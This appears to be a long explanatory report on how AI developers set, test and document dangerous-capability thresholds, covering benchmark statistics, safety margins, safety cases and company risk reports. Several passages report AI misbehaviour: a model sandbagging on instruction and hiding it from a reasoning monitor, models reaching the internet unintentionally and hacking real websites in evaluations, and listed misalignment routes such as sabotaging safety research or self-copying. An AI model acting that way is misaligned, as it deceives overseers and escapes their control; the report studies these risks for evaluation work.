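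A threshold that a developer has derived from a tolerance makes the judgment easier still, because each input can be inspected. Suppose the developer in the invented example raises its threshold from 40% to 54%. It might have found good evidence that criminals extract money only half as often as it had assumed, so that the third step succeeds with a probability of 0.1. The limit of one added attack a year then allows the second step's probability of success to reach 0.20, which corresponds to 54%. Or it might have doubled its tolerance to $100 million, which also allows the second step to reach 0.20. Both changes produce the same threshold, but the first corrects an estimate while the second accepts twice as much harm, and only a record of the inputs shows which one the developer made.

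## Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold

The developer in the invented example has set its threshold at a score of 40% on a hacking benchmark and now has a model to test. The model's score will come from a limited number of tasks under particular conditions, and criminals might get better results from the model than the testers do. The developer may be able to show that the model is below the threshold (ruling the threshold out) or that the model has reached it (ruling the threshold in), but often the evidence shows neither.

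### Reading a level from a difficulty curve

Many thresholds concern how hard a task a model can do, so a developer needs a way to turn success rates into a level of difficulty. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes one method. Irregular sorts its tasks by difficulty, recommends running each one several times, and calculates the success rate at each level. The success rate usually starts near 100%, falls through a middle range as tasks get harder, and ends near zero. The testers choose a cut-off in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the success rate drops to it.

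Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 40% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and none at level 5. With linear interpolation between levels, its capability level is about 4.2 for a 10% cut-off, 2.7 for a 50% cut-off and 1.2 for a 90% cut-off.

The right cut-off depends on how easily the attacker can try again after a failure. If retrying is easy and attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so a low cut-off makes sense. A higher cut-off suits attacks where the first failure alerts the defenders or uses up scarce material.

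The cut-off must also match the assumption behind the threshold. SaferAI asked its experts to imagine a model that could solve a task more than 90% of the time. A developer that combined their estimates with a 10% cut-off would treat occasional success as reliable and overestimate the risk.

Some benchmarks build a similar choice into their scoring. ExploitBench, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives a model five attempts at each of 41 known software vulnerabilities and awards full marks for a vulnerability if any attempt succeeds completely. A model with an independent 10% chance of complete success on each attempt would score at least 41%.

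Real curves can be less tidy than the invented one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

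Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, perhaps because the labels don't match how difficult the tasks are for a model. Its curve would cross a 35% cut-off three times, giving no single level. With a 10% cut-off, both models fall between Hard and Elite, although Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol only 34. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but defends using one because decisions often require it. A developer can avoid most of the loss by publishing the whole curve beside the number.

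### How many tasks are enough?

In the invented example, the model solves 17 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. Its score of 34% is below the threshold, but a different set of 50 similar tasks would probably have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate. One standard version is the Wilson interval, which OpenAI uses for some of its charts. For an observed success rate *p* on *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

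(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 17 successes in 50 tasks, the interval runs from about 22% to 48%. On the experts' pooled curve, those scores correspond to $23 million to $78 million of added harm a year. That range includes the $50 million tolerance, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. If the model had solved 102 of 300 tasks, also 34%, the interval would run from about 29% to 39.5%, which is just below the 40% threshold. With 50 tasks, the interval would fall entirely below 40% only if the model solved 13 or fewer.

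Running the same 50 tasks six times shows how consistent the model is on those tasks, but it gives less information about other tasks than running 300 different ones would. If the model solves the same 17 every time, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on others.

A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Excluding a rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures, and excluding 1% takes 299. Irregular had only seven Elite challenges. If they are typical of tasks at that level, a model that can solve about a third of such tasks could have failed all seven.

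How much sampling error matters depends on the wording of the threshold. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack under those conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so, because the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 60%.

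Sampling error can also affect a reassuring result. To measure Astra's ability to automate AI research, OpenAI tested whether it could fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI judged to be below its indicative threshold for High capability. The interval around that score runs from about 63% to 88%, so unless the threshold is above 88%, Astra could have scored below it by chance.

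### Errors that more tasks do not remove

A larger sample narrows the interval around a score but doesn't correct bias in the score. Weak capability elicitation and deliberate underperformance make a model look less able than it is, so they can undermine a finding that it is below a threshold but not a finding that it has reached one. Leaked test questions make a model look more able than it is, which can undermine a finding that it has reached a threshold. A test that differs from the real task can overstate or understate the model's ability.

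Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort that realistic attackers would make, and some developers keep versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions for this purpose. AISI plots the number of attack steps a model completes against the amount of text it processes and writes, so readers can see how much the result depends on that amount.

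Refusals cause a similar problem. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That would give about 86%, so either method would put Astra above the threshold.

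Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities during training inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then succeeded with another known one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory alone doesn't explain its lead.

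Answers can also leak through a test's design. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the working proteins among five candidates and was not told that only one worked. Some interim versions inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI has since retired the test.

**Deliberate underperformance.** A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

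Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. But the possible error is large. In the invented example, a 16-point drop would make a model with a true score of 50% appear to score 34%.

Tests can understate or overstate risk when they differ from the real task. Experts in the Cybench pilot disagreed over the gap between hacking puzzles and real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing one model at a time can miss what an attacker could do with two models whose strengths complement each other. A test may also overstate risk by leaving out obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials.

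A test that is easier than the real task can help show that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI asks models to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function, after giving them the results for about half of the changes. Designing something new would be harder, so OpenAI argues that a model that does poorly on this test may also lack that more dangerous ability. The argument fails if a model is bad at this kind of prediction but good at other kinds of design.

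These are only some of the possible errors. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. All 26 had significant weaknesses in at least one respect. Some remedies make a benchmark less useful for other purposes. For example, keeping questions private makes them less likely to end up in training data, but researchers make faster progress with questions they can download.

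### Leaving a safety margin

Developers can allow for some of these errors with a safety margin, a gap between the score that triggers action and the capability they consider dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for techniques that users will discover after release and treating test results as valid only for a limited time.

The size of the margin needs evidence too. A developer can estimate it by retesting an older model with current tools and seeing how much its score has risen. Suppose the developer in the invented example finds a gain of 10 points in a year. If it tests each model once a year, it should act at 30%, not 40%.

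The model that solved 102 of 300 tasks no longer passes. Its interval of 29% to 39.5% was below 40%, but nearly all of it is above 30%. A model could solve at most 74 of the 300 tasks, or about 25%, and still pass. The warning line from the earlier example, which allowed only for models improving between tests, would also have to drop from 25% to 15%.

In a bad case, the model's true score is 39.5% and better tools add 10 points, for a total of 49.5%. On the experts' curve, that score corresponds to about $83 million of added harm a year. To stay within the $50 million tolerance, the developer's safeguards would have to prevent about 40% of the added attacks.

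A margin works only for errors whose size the developer can estimate. Nobody has a good estimate of how far a sandbagging model might lower its score, and no margin can correct a test that measures the wrong skill. A wide margin also leads the developer to restrict or delay more models that are harmless.

### Combining several tests

A threat usually requires several abilities, and there may be more than one way to carry it out. For each threat, Irregular therefore lists every combination of abilities that would be enough. A model poses the threat if it has all the abilities in any one combination. In Irregular's example, the threat is an AI system that attacks large company networks by itself. A model that can only write deceptive emails doesn't pose that threat, but the risk is much greater if it also has basic skills in exploiting flaws and moving through a network.

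Ruling the threat out is harder than showing that a model poses it. A developer can show that the model poses the threat by finding one complete combination, but to rule it out, the developer has to show that every combination is missing something, including combinations nobody has thought of.

The rule for combining tests also affects how often the overall result is wrong. Suppose a developer runs four tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and acts if any one of them exceeds its limit. If the errors are independent, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If the developer acts only when all four exceed their limits, false alarms become very rare, but the developer misses more dangerous models. When each test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, all four will detect it only 66% of the time. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weak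 prompting can lower every score.

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had High capability in biology. It took three of the limits from the 80th percentile of a group of experts, and the limit for tacit knowledge from the experts' most common answers:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
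| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

After the adjustment for refusals, Astra exceeded three of the four limits, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The system card doesn't state how many limits Astra had to exceed for that decision, so a reader could not have predicted the outcome if it had exceeded only two.

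Even the fourth result is less reassuring than it appears. The test had 108 questions, so the interval around the adjusted score of 45.4% runs from about 36% to 55%, which includes the limit of 54%. The limit is also uncertain because it comes from only 19 scientists.

The Frontier Model Forum explains why expert performance can be a natural cutoff for ruling out risk. If a novice with a model still does much worse than an expert, the need for expertise remains an obstacle. This assumes that a novice becomes dangerous only near expert level. Exceeding the cutoff doesn't prove that there is a risk, since someone who answers questions like an expert may still fail in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

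### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the invented example, the interval of 22% to 48% contains the 40% threshold, so the model could be above or below it. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, it must add safeguards. If someone must instead show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer can go ahead without safeguards.

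Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, stronger safeguards applied unless Anthropic had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

One argument for requiring a developer to show that its model is below a threshold is that missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, while unnecessary ones inconvenience users. The requirement also gives the developer a reason to run more test tasks, because a small sample produces a wide uncertainty interval that is less likely to fall entirely below the threshold. If critics instead had to show that the model was above the threshold, the developer would benefit from testing less.

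Weak elicitation remains a problem under either rule because it lowers the score. A developer that makes little effort to bring out a model's abilities can more easily appear to have met its burden, so a rule that puts the burden on the developer also needs to require evidence of adequate elicitation.

The main argument against the rule is that it can stop distinguishing between models. As models improve, developers may be unable to rule out that any given model has reached a threshold, whether it is just below it or far above it. Every new model then gets the same safeguards, and test results no longer affect the decision. Safeguards also burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's extra checks might slow or stop their work, including the work of people defending computer systems.

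### When a test is saturated

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer show that they fall short of a threshold. On a difficulty curve, this happens when the success rate is still above the cut-off at the hardest level. If the hardest level is 5, the cut-off is 10%, and a model solves 40% of tasks at that level, its capability level is above 5, but the test can't show how far above.

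Most tests that developers use to rule out a threshold are made easier than the real task, so that failing them is evidence that a model can't do the real task. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, and needs a harder one to learn more.

OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because models had saturated them. It is considering retiring two of the four biology tests above for the same reason. Both were among the three on which Astra exceeded the limit, which means much of the evidence for the High rating comes from tests that OpenAI considers nearly saturated.

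The highest possible score on a test can be well below 100%. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one cybersecurity benchmark sometimes misjudged whether a model had found the right flaw, which limited how high a model could score. A developer that didn't know this might think a model had room to improve when it had already reached the highest score the test allowed.

Harder tests take more time and expertise to build. OpenAI's new biology tests for the Critical level use unpublished laboratory data, which reduces the risk of leaks. But OpenAI says setting thresholds for these tests is difficult, and its preliminary thresholds are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Developers also use human judgment when they lack benchmarks that are hard enough, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its own staff about Claude Opus 4.6.

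### Three findings and their evidence

Two decisions by developers and one government test show how much the evidence behind a finding can vary:

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI's test of two Astra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| Finding | Anthropic could not rule out its threshold for help with weapons | OpenAI judged that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Both models broke into a well-defended simulated network |
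| Main evidence | Studies with people, expert testing and question sets | Benchmarks and attacks on real software in a laboratory | 23 completed runs on one network |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic deployed under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had tested whether the model could help people acquire biological weapons, asked experts to probe it, and given it questions and tasks in virology and other areas of biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that these tests did not rule out the level of help that called for ASL-3. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards.

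Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described the model as "close enough that we can't rule it out" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, but the company never claimed to have shown that the model was dangerous. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

The precaution was relatively easy to take because Anthropic had prepared for it. The company had considered the possibility when it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and by May 2025 it had built a system to block a narrow range of weapons-related content and introduced more than 100 security controls. A company with no safeguards ready would have had a much stronger incentive to interpret the same evidence as reassuring.

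OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given preliminary results, the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. It had therefore taken the early precautions because it could not show that the model lacked the capability, and only later claimed that the model had it.

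A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The strongest published evidence concerns the first, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws and produced working attacks on both.

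Astra's first success against the browser took 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI then asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts' check, OpenAI might have counted a success against an easier target.

These results are convincing evidence that Astra can do such work, because a working attack that uses unknown flaws is hard to explain by leaked questions or lucky guesses. They are weaker evidence about how many systems it can defeat, because OpenAI describes two targets in detail and the threshold refers to "many". Irregular tested a wider range and found successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets.

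The difference may be partly due to elicitation. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 assisting AI agents, whereas Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. Still, OpenAI had to use judgment to extrapolate from these results to many well-defended systems, and it doesn't explain that step in detail.

AISI's test is more relevant to the second condition, which concerns new kinds of attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had been through a security review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's earlier simulation, which Claude Mythos Preview completed, used a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had planted an attack route.

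GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's blog post on the test (2026) presents these results as evidence of a rapid advance since April.

Twelve successes in a row make a low success rate on this network very unlikely. A model with a true rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. But all the runs used the same network, so they provide much less information about how the models would do on other networks.

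The test conditions also limit what the result shows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model extra access. Real defenders might have noticed the attack and stopped it. The extra access makes the result weaker evidence that the model could break in from outside, and only repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered.

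The third condition was that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate for a test of capability, since refusals would have hidden what the models could do, but it means that the success rates are not estimates of the risk from the public versions. That risk depends on how often attackers can get past the safeguards, which OpenAI measured separately. On its set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

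## Writing the reasoning down

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on four biology tests and its verdict, but not the rule connecting them. An outsider can retrace a decision only if the developer writes down every step from the test results to the decision, including steps that seemed obvious.

### What the record should contain

The record should begin with the tolerance, including its unit, its scope and who set it. Without a written tolerance, a company can estimate the harm and then decide that the amount is acceptable. Recording who set the tolerance also lets readers see whether those people stood to profit from the release.

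The developer next sets out the risk model, with a figure for each step and the source of each figure, so that readers can spot anything missing. In the invented example, a developer that forgot a model might lead criminals to attempt more attacks would estimate the harm at $300 million when it could be $450 million. Readers who saw only the final figure would not be able to spot the omission.

The developer should record the date it set the threshold and the date of every change to it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the developer changed the threshold after seeing the test results.

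For each test, the developer should describe the model version, the tools and number of attempts the model had, and what counted as success. Readers can use these details to spot weak elicitation or mismatches, such as applying experts' estimates for a model that solves a task nearly every time to one that solves it one time in ten. The developer should include margins of error, because a model can score below a threshold by luck. It should also report every relevant test it ran, since a company that runs ten tests and publishes only the four most reassuring results can mislead readers even if every published score is accurate.

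The inference from the results to the finding deserves its own entry. Writing it out may show that the results do not establish the finding, for instance when the result is "the model did worse than 19 scientists on 108 questions" and the finding is "the model could not help a novice build a weapon".

The entry on safeguards should give the share of harm they prevent, how the developer measured that share, and which users the safeguards cover. Readers can then see when safeguards work well but don't apply to everyone, and the developer can state the residual risk.

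Recording dissent keeps readers from mistaking an average for agreement, as they could have in the Cybench pilot. Recording who made the decision shows whether the same people assessed the model and approved its release. The developer should also state what evidence would change the finding. If it can't, it probably didn't reach the finding by weighing evidence. An expiry date keeps the developer from relying on an old result after users have found better ways to use the model.

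### A specimen record

Suppose the developer in the invented example has tested the model that solved 102 of 300 tasks. It has also built safeguards and paid specialists to attempt 200 attacks against them. Its record might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with safeguards, 30 June |
| Tolerance | $50 million of added harm a year from this kind of attack, compared with criminals who have no AI. The board set it on 10 January because no regulator had set one. |
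| Risk model | 200 attempts a year. Without AI, the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Each successful attack costs $50 million. These figures come from incident reports. A panel of experts estimated how much the model helps with the second step. |
| Threshold | 40% on the hacking benchmark, with action at 30% to allow for a year of better tools. Fixed on 1 March, before testing, and unchanged since. |
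| Test conditions | Final model with refusals removed and the same tools that customers will have. Ten attempts at each task, with nine successes needed to count as solved. |
| Results | 34% of tasks solved, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 39.5%. The developer ran no other tests of this ability. |
| Inference | Most of the interval is above 30%, so the developer can't rule out that the model will reach the threshold within a year. In a bad case it would score 49.5% and add $83 million of harm. |
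| Safeguards | They stopped 110 of the 200 test attacks, or 55%, with an interval of 48% to 62%. They cover all customers, staff and contractors. |
| Residual risk | $37 million a year in the bad case, or $43 million if the safeguards stop only 48% of added attacks |
| Dissent | One expert estimates that a model scoring 40% would add $150 million of harm, which the safeguards would reduce only to about $68 million. |
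| Who decided | The chief executive, after advice from a committee whose members did not build the model |
| What would change the finding | A new test whose interval extends above 47%, safeguards that stop less than 40% of added attacks, or signs that the model is leading criminals to attempt more attacks. The finding expires after a year. |

A reader can check the arithmetic. If the safeguards stop 55% of the added attacks, 45% of the $83 million remains, or about $37 million. The 47% in the last row comes from working backwards from a residual risk of $50 million. Dividing that by 0.45 gives about $111 million of added harm without the safeguards. On the experts' curve, that corresponds to a score of about 57%, and the developer subtracts 10 points to allow for better tools, which leaves 47%.

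Readers can also use the record to find weak points in the decision. The release meets the tolerance under the experts' pooled estimate but not under the dissenting expert's estimate, so a reader who finds that expert more convincing should oppose the release. Another weak point is the assumption that safeguards which stopped 55% of attacks by paid specialists would stop the same share of attacks by real criminals.

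If the developer had written only that the model scored 34%, below the 40% threshold, and that it considered the risk low, both statements could have been true. But readers would not know that the decision depended on the safeguards or that an expert disagreed.

### Reports that companies already write

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to contain much of this reasoning. The company must explain how it chose the threats it assessed, present its test results and other evidence, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It must then analyse the risk that remains from each threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report.

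A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Reports appear only every three to six months, so a powerful new model could be in use for half a year without a published analysis. To prevent this, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

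Anthropic's policy does not require a numerical tolerance or a probability of harm, and it does not require the company to publish internal disagreement. Staff feedback on the draft goes to the executives who approve the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable under the criteria it set in advance. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much as the last row of the specimen does.

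The Model Report includes the company's risk estimates, the results of its risk modelling, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the company from showing only flattering examples. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

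California's SB 53 is binding but requires less. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require the developer to estimate a probability or justify the level of risk it accepts, so the quality of the reasoning depends largely on what the developer commits to in its framework.

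OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the California law and the EU's AI Act in a single document, and it draws on general standards for managing AI risk such as ISO 42001.

STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it must explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a human baseline performed, and how they interpret the results. They must say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, but they do not have to estimate how many people might use that capability or how much harm those people would do.

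| Form | Main reader | Required reasoning from score to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The public, with redactions | Full, but words are enough |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office | Full, with a justification for accepting the risk |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | A summary of the developer's own assessment |
| STREAM | Readers of test results | From the score to the capability only |

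The EU form is the closest to the specimen, but most people will never see a completed one. Outsiders who want to follow a company's full reasoning currently have a better chance with Anthropic's reports, though Anthropic could stop producing them by changing its own policy.

### Safety cases

All of these forms specify topics that a report must cover. A company could write a good chapter on each topic without showing how the chapters together support a conclusion. A safety case starts from the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

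Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for one kind of safety case in 2024. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, in this case through cyberattacks. The template divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm, with a risk model for each. It has to argue that the list leaves out nothing important.
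2. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for parts of a real attack. It has to argue that a model which can't do these tasks couldn't give an attacker dangerous help.
3. It specifies the test conditions, and argues that they bring out what a real attacker could get from the model.
4. It presents the results, which have to show that the model fails the tasks.

A critic can dispute the claim in each step separately. For example, the two groups in the Cybench pilot disagreed about the second step because they drew different conclusions about real attacks from the same puzzles. Readers of an ordinary table of benchmark scores would see only the fourth step and have to guess the others.

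A developer can make an inability argument only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI could no longer make this argument for Astra after judging that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold against people trying to defeat them, which is harder to show with a fixed set of tests.

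A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to reach the conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. A safety case's structure makes a poor argument easier to find, but someone still has to check the argument.

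OpenAI has so far treated safety cases as a goal. On 28 September 2026, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, and was still working on a framework for them.

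OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

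Weak evidence can therefore delay a model. But a company can review a model's safety without writing a safety case, which sets out a structured argument. Neither the September guidelines nor the November overview is a safety case for a particular model, so outsiders can't use them to judge how convincing OpenAI's arguments would be.

### The argument in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, at 186 pages, comes closer to a published safety case, especially in its section on misalignment. In that section, Anthropic considers whether its models might act against the company's intentions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, corrupting its successors' training data, or copying itself to outside computers.

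Anthropic divides the problem by type of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But it fills in the formula with words. thezvi goes through the claims, which amount to this:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
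| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |

Readers can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" without knowing what numbers the words stand for. If the words in the second row mean a 1 in 100 chance of misalignment and safeguards that fail half the time, the chance of unprevented harm is 1 in 200. If they mean a 1 in 10,000 chance and safeguards that fail a third of the time, it is 1 in 30,000. The formula shows readers what the conclusion depends on, but not which of these estimates Anthropic believes.

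Much of the argument depends on a further claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misaligned behaviour. If that is true, Anthropic's failure to find serious misalignment is good evidence that there is little to find. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if this one is false. Recording this is useful because it shows critics which claim to focus on.

thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem even if its models hid nothing. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

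Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The Next Web reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

The problem with that explanation is that Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which it analyses separately, as "low". As thezvi notes, the total risk must be at least that high. The arguments could therefore support "very low" overall only if "low" meant something different in the two places. If Anthropic had used numbers, the inconsistency would have been easy to see.

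Anthropic also revised a weapons rating it had already published. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so the usual reviews could not catch any misuse.

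When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a model to search the exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. More than half came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but takes it as a sign that there may be similar gaps it doesn't know about. It has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

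Anthropic had misjudged which users its safeguards covered, and the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. The test results played no part in this correction. The specimen record could be wrong in the same way. Its safeguards stop 55% of added attacks and need to stop 40%. If three in ten of those attacks came through an unprotected channel, the safeguards would stop only 38.5%, and the release would no longer meet the tolerance in the bad case. The record should therefore list the users that safeguards cover, so that staff who know of an exception can object.

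### What does "low" mean?

In its February report, Anthropic used three different descriptions of risk for its four threats:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

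It isn't clear how these descriptions rank. "Very low but not negligible" presumably means a higher risk than "very low", but that would imply that a "very low" risk is negligible, which Anthropic did not claim.

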